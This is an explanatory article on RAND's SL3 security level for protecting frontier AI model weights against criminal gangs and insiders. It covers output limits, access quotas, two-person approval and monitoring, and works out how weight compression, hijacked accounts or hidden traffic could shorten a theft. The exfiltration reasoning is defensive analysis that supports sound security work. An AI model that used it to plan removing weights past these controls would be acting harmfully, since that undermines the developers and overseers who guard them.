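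Companies often fail to close former employees' accounts, although doing so costs almost nothing. Block, which owns the payment service Cash App, disclosed in April 2022 that a former employee had downloaded customer reports after leaving, and it had to contact about 8.2 million current and former customers. Closing the account on the employee's last day would have prevented that theft, but it would have been too late to stop Ding, who had moved files to his personal account months earlier. A developer can withdraw access to the weights as soon as someone resigns, and check what that person copied in the preceding months while it can still ask them about it.

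## What more is needed against professional criminal groups?

RAND designed SL3 to stop both crime syndicates and dishonest employees. SL3 keeps the whole baseline and adds controls that can still work when an attacker has a valid account, a zero-day or an accomplice on the staff. Its biggest change is to stop even trusted researchers from reading the weight files directly.

### Assume the attacker is already inside

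For SL3, RAND tells developers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities. An attacker may be an employee, have zero-days, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. A gang that searches for months will probably find a flaw, however quickly the company installs patches.

A developer can defend against a professional gang mainly by reducing its own attack surface, which is everything an attacker can try, such as programs, accounts and connections. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that for a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". Any program that can open the weights should therefore do only a few simple things and contain as little outside code as possible.

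Some flaws will remain, so SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should protect the weights even if the other fails completely. Suppose lab.example relies on hardware-key login and a check of the employee's laptop. These count as one layer because the identity provider runs both, and a criminal with an administrator's account there can get past both. A separate machine that limits how much data can leave the weight store would be a second layer if it has its own administrators.

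If a gang has a one in ten chance of getting past each of two independent security layers, its chance of getting past both is one in 100. But if the same stolen login opens both, the chance is still one in ten. RAND therefore has testers attack each layer separately and counts the whole system as failed if either layer fails.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

SL3 prohibits the untracked copies that SL2 allows. The developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed stores, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and employees can't create more. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve any new authorised copy.

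The machines that hold the weights or their encryption keys aren't used for less secure work, and the developer doesn't share them with other companies, as cloud customers often share machines. The developer can still use a cloud provider, but only on a network reserved for sensitive data. Anyone walking from a public area to the machines has to pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards search the premises for intruders often, for example every hour, and for unauthorised devices about once a month.

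RAND also limits how many people have each kind of access. At most 100 may run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 may work on the weights in an isolated room, and 20 may make copies. Nobody has permanent access. RAND doesn't explain how it chose these numbers. Approval by several people matters more than the exact limit, because even a group of 20 is vulnerable if a criminal takes over one person's laptop.

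At SL3, no outside service may have access to the weights. Taken literally, this rule would prevent a developer from letting a hosting company such as Fireworks run its closed model. Suppliers that could access other sensitive material must be as secure as the developer itself, a much higher standard than SL2's review of each new supplier.

### Three ways to work with the weights

At SL3, people work with the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult. RAND suggests three such interfaces, and a developer can use different ones for different jobs.

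| | Vetted functions | Limited output | Isolated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can do | Call a few functions that the security team has reviewed | Run any code next to the weights | Run any code and see unlimited output |
| What prevents copying | The functions don't reveal the weights | Very little data can leave | No electronic device can leave |
| Suitable for | The public service and routine fine-tuning | Experiments that need more freedom | The most demanding research |
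| Main weakness | A harmless-looking function may leak weights | The limit may be too generous | High cost, and room for few people |

For the public service, a vetted function accepts text and returns text. For fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions that only trusted researchers can use. One runs the model on numerical input and returns the final layer's output. The other takes the changes a researcher wants in that output and computes the corresponding changes in the input.

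The security team has to consider what someone could extract by calling a function many times. Even if a function returned only one weight per call, a program that called it a million times a second would collect all the weights of a trillion-weight model in less than 12 days.

With limited output, researchers upload code and data to the server through one connection and receive results through a second, deliberately slow one. Reviewers don't need to understand every experiment, because even malicious code can't send out more than the limit.

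In the isolated room, engineers use a computer that has no network connection and no working ports, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving. The method relies on the fact that a person can memorize or write down very little of the data. RAND warns that it may become harder to tell whether someone is carrying a digital device.

### How much can researchers take out?

RAND's example target for limited output is that less than 1% of the weights' size leaves the server in a year, so a complete theft would take more than a century. Its example server is limited to 400 KB an hour, which adds up to 3.5 GB a year. That is 0.7% of a 500 GB model, so stealing the whole model would take about 143 years.

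Researchers may hardly notice such a limit if they only read their results. RAND estimates that a person can read at most about 100 bits a second, and 400 KB an hour is almost nine times that rate.

RAND also describes a more generous arrangement that doesn't fit its own target. Each approved researcher gets a quota of 1 GB a month, and the developer limits the number of accounts with quotas, for example to 50. Together, 50 accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or the whole 500 GB model in ten months. A single account could take 12 GB a year, or 2.4% of the model. If all 100 people RAND allows to have this kind of access had quotas, the total would be 1.2 TB a year.

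The quotas would still stop many thieves. One bribed researcher would need about 42 years to take 500 GB, and a gang with five researchers' accounts would need more than eight years. But a criminal with an administrator's login to the identity provider might control all 50 accounts.

The developer can fix this by limiting the server's total output and dividing it among researchers. If the limit were 5 GB a year, each of 50 researchers would have about 8 MB a month, enough for nearly 2,800 pages of plain text. A researcher who needs more could use colleagues' unused share.

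### How compression weakens the limits

These calculations assume that the thief copies 4 bits of each weight. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves could copy much less. A company that compresses its own model needs it to keep running quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair much of the damage with further training.

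The paper reports compression of 16 to 100 times with little loss, which could shorten a theft from months to days. Those ratios are relative to 16 bits per weight, but RAND already assumes 4. The best-supported result is a copy with 1.15 bits per weight, about 3.5 times smaller than the copy RAND assumes. After the repair, a small model with 1.5 billion weights scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

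The evidence for larger models is weaker. Compressing a model with 7 billion weights to about 1.5 bits per weight lowered its score from 70.5% to 48.5% on a test where guessing gives about 25%. It received only a twentieth as much repair training, which may explain part of the drop. For a model with 70 billion weights, Brown and colleagues suggest that 0.1 bits per weight might be enough, a compression of 160 times. But they measured only how close the compressed numbers were to the originals, not whether the model still worked.

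For a model with one trillion weights, the results would change the time a theft takes as follows.

| Bits copied per weight | Size of the copy | One server at 400 KB an hour | One account with 1 GB a month | 50 such accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (RAND's assumption) | 500 GB | 143 years | 42 years | 10 months |
| 1.15 (tested on a small model) | 144 GB | 41 years | 12 years | 3 months |
| 0.1 (not tested on any task) | 12.5 GB | 3.6 years | 1 year | 8 days |

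The 400 KB limit still works well at 1.15 bits, but the quotas are much too high if a criminal controls all the accounts. At 0.1 bits, one insider could steal the model in about a year.

RAND partly anticipated this, advising developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably much less. For a trillion-weight model stored at 16 bits, a tenth is 200 GB, not far above the 144 GB copy. A developer that also wanted to keep yearly output below 1% of a 12.5 GB copy would have to limit the server to 125 MB a year. Split among 50 researchers, that is about 800 pages of text each, which is tight but not absurd for a model the developer considers dangerous.

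A shorter theft also gives the developer less time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume that a careful thief has a 0.1% chance of being caught each day. At that rate, a theft lasting 1,000 days would go unnoticed 37% of the time, and one lasting ten days 99% of the time.

Developers can do little to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues tried a training method for this and gained only 3–10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the developer made a copy. Adding one takes a tenth of a second, and it survived a short round of further training, though they didn't test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark could show which storage system stolen weights came from and make them riskier to buy, but it doesn't prevent theft.

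### The public service needs far more output

SL3 doesn't put such a strict limit on the public service, which has to send answers to all its users. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text. That adds up to 3 TB a day, six times the size of a 500 GB model. An intruder who controlled the server could try to hide pieces of the weights in this traffic.

SL4 limits all output, for example to 5% of the weights' size a year. If that limit covered the whole service, a 500 GB model would be allowed 25 GB of output a year, which the service would use up in about 12 minutes.

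This helps explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that barely affects legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. Judging by the arithmetic, the supporters seem right about research servers and the critics about a popular public service, at least with limits this strict.

Developers could reduce the amount of data the service sends out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that text compresses much better than weights do, so a developer could compress answers before they leave the data centre and lower the limit on outgoing data. Images are harder to accommodate, because sending each user one image a day would increase the output about 50 times. Brown and colleagues suggest producing images and speech on other machines, so that the servers holding the language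 model's weights send out only text.

The limit is more reliable if it is in hardware. An intruder who takes over a server may be able to switch off a limit in its software, but can't make a slow cable carry more data. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposal for the highest RAND level, recommends such physical limits because they work even if nobody notices the theft, but only if the model is much larger than the output users need. A developer at SL3 could use them on its research servers, where that condition holds.

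### Approval by two people

A criminal who takes over an engineer's laptop might try to change the program that loads the model so that it also sends the weights to another computer. At SL2, the engineer's account may be enough to make that change. At SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and security staff must review a sensitive action before it takes effect. The criminal then has to deceive the reviewers or take over more accounts.

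Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends a similar rule, under which nobody has permanent access to critical systems and anyone who needs to use them asks a colleague for temporary access and gives a reason. Banks and drug makers already use comparable checks. Anthropic argued that even new AI companies without large budgets could adopt this rule.

The review rule only works if people can't bypass it. Many code systems have an emergency option that skips review, and an administrator may be able to edit files directly. RAND says the developer must close these routes. Reviewers may also approve a long change without reading it properly, especially when a trusted colleague says it is urgent.

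A criminal who controls two laptops could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. SL4 counters this with a waiting period of at least 24 hours, so that others can see the change and block it. Developers could adopt the waiting period before reaching SL4 for the few programs that open the weights, since these should rarely need an urgent update.

### Noticing what gets through

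At SL3, software must continuously monitor for unusual activity around the weights. It looks for more outgoing data than usual, long connections, many new connections, and large amounts of output that a person couldn't read. It also adds up each user's activity over many sessions, and the activity of all users over the same period, so a thief can't avoid notice simply by copying a little each day or spreading the work over many accounts. Staff also manually check a sample of the traffic.

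The developer keeps a protected reference copy of all software that affects the weights' security and frequently compares it with the software in use. A difference may mean that someone has tampered with the loading program. Often the cause will be an honest mistake, which the team still has to correct.

A cheaper trap is a honeypot, such as a fake set of weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has a reason to open. If anyone reads the files, the security team gets an alert. A few fake files are worth trying because criminals who have just broken in have to search for the real weights. However, many of RAND's experts considered honeypots ineffective, and an insider who knows where the real weights are may never touch the fake ones.

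SL3 also includes an insider programme, which the baseline lacks. The company checks every employee's background and thoroughly screens people with access to the weights every six months. It tells staff that it monitors access, and teaches them to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US defence study which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases that led to a conviction. A good reporting system might have stopped some of those thefts earlier. However, the study counted only thieves who were caught, and colleagues may be more likely to remember a warning sign after an arrest.

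The developer hires an elite outside team to test these defenses by attacking the system. RAND recommends people who have found serious flaws in major software and know how skilled groups work. The testers can ask for any access that would help them test a particular part. By giving them an administrator's account, the developer can find out whether one layer still protects the weights after the other has failed.

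The developer needs enough people to run these controls. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen, or 5% of the workforce if that is larger. That is 100 people at a company with 2,000 employees, but almost a quarter of the staff at a start-up with 100. A small developer may find it easier to store its weights with a larger company that already has such a team, though it would then have to reconcile this with the ban on outside services.

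### NIST SP 800-171 and the suspended CMMC

SL3 also includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, or equivalent ones. This standard protects sensitive but unclassified US government information held by outside companies. The version the defence department uses has 110 requirements.

RAND also expected Level 3 of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's scheme for checking its contractors, to be useful against skilled criminals, because it is designed to counter persistent, well-organised attackers. According to SecurityWeek, Level 3 adds 24 stricter requirements from another NIST standard, SP 800-172, and a government assessment every three years.

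On July 13, 2026, the US Department of War (also called the Department of Defense) suspended the phase of CMMC that was due to start on November 10. For now, CMMC can require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, so no contractor has to reach Level 3. The department still enforces the 110 requirements through self-assessments and some government checks.

Critics had called the scheme too expensive for smaller companies. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its review, over half of which supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

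The suspension barely changes what SL3 requires of a developer, because RAND refers only to CMMC's security measures, not its assessment, and developers can still follow those measures. But outsiders have lost a possible way to check whether they do, since a government assessment would have been better evidence than a developer's own description. The assessment would not have covered output limits for weights, though, which are specific to AI.

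### Would SL3 slow research too much?

The main objection to these controls is that researchers would get less done. They would wait for approvals, lose direct access to the files and have to rewrite their tools. RAND concedes that much existing software doesn't fit any of the three interfaces. This includes popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of how a model works inside. RAND also accepts that security reviews may cause significant delays.

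A monthly download quota would probably hurt interpretability researchers most, because they often save the numbers that a model produces at each layer. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number, one token generates 2 MB. A quota of 1 GB would then cover 500 tokens, or about 375 words. A team that normally downloads these numbers for thousands of documents couldn't work within that limit.

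RAND replies that better interfaces remove much of the conflict. The team could run its analysis on the server that holds the weights and download only the finding, which may be a few kilobytes. Its code can use any amount of data on the server, because the limit applies only to what leaves. Work that doesn't fit this approach can be done in the isolated room. Anthropic likewise admitted that security can interfere with productivity, but thought that creative solutions could limit the effect.

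This is a good reply for most research, since many people only need to send the model text or start a training job. It is less convincing while engineers are rebuilding tools that hundreds of people use. The delay could put a developer well behind in a close race with its competitors. But most of the rebuilding only has to happen once, and it is less work for a company that does it before its research team grows. Smaller models without dangerous abilities don't need the same protection, so researchers can do much of their early work on those.

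### Where a baseline company should start

Limiting what data can leave a server and removing direct read access to the weights are probably the most effective controls against criminals. A gang may get in through a phone call, a poisoned package or a bribe, but it still has to copy the weights out. Controls on that last step work however the gang got in, even if nobody anticipated the method. They depend on keeping the weights in few places, because an output limit on one server doesn't protect a forgotten copy on another.

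The next priority is to require two people to approve any change to the output limit. Otherwise, one engineer or administrator could remove it, and a criminal would need only that person's account. Automatic detection is also valuable if it can block a transfer by itself, since a person may respond too late. Background checks and building searches matter less against a gang that works from abroad, though they help against its accomplices.

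The most effective controls take the longest to introduce, so a company at SL2 could begin with the easier ones:

1. Require a second person's approval for changes to the weight store, its permissions and the program that loads the model. Most code systems already offer this.
2. Give people access to the weights for a limited time, with a stated reason.
3. Move the weights to a few dedicated stores and stop employees from making other copies.
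4. Block unusually large transfers automatically, and place a few fake weight files as traps.
5. Limit the output of one research server, and move teams to it as their tools become ready.

A company could do the first two within weeks if its managers support them. The last may take many months, so engineers should start on it early. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before they invest in the next, but makes an exception for slow measures when a company needs to reach several levels within a few years. That exception applies to a developer that expects its next model to attract syndicates.

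### Which developers promise this protection?

Anthropic publicly promised in May 2025 to protect its most capable models against organised criminals, but not against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have also signed the security chapter of the EU's code, which requires them to prepare for attackers outside government. None of these promises is a commitment to SL3, and outsiders have little means of checking them. A customer usually can't find out, for example, how many people can copy a developer's weights. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve developers' safety frameworks and gave seven a score of zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Some developers had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why.
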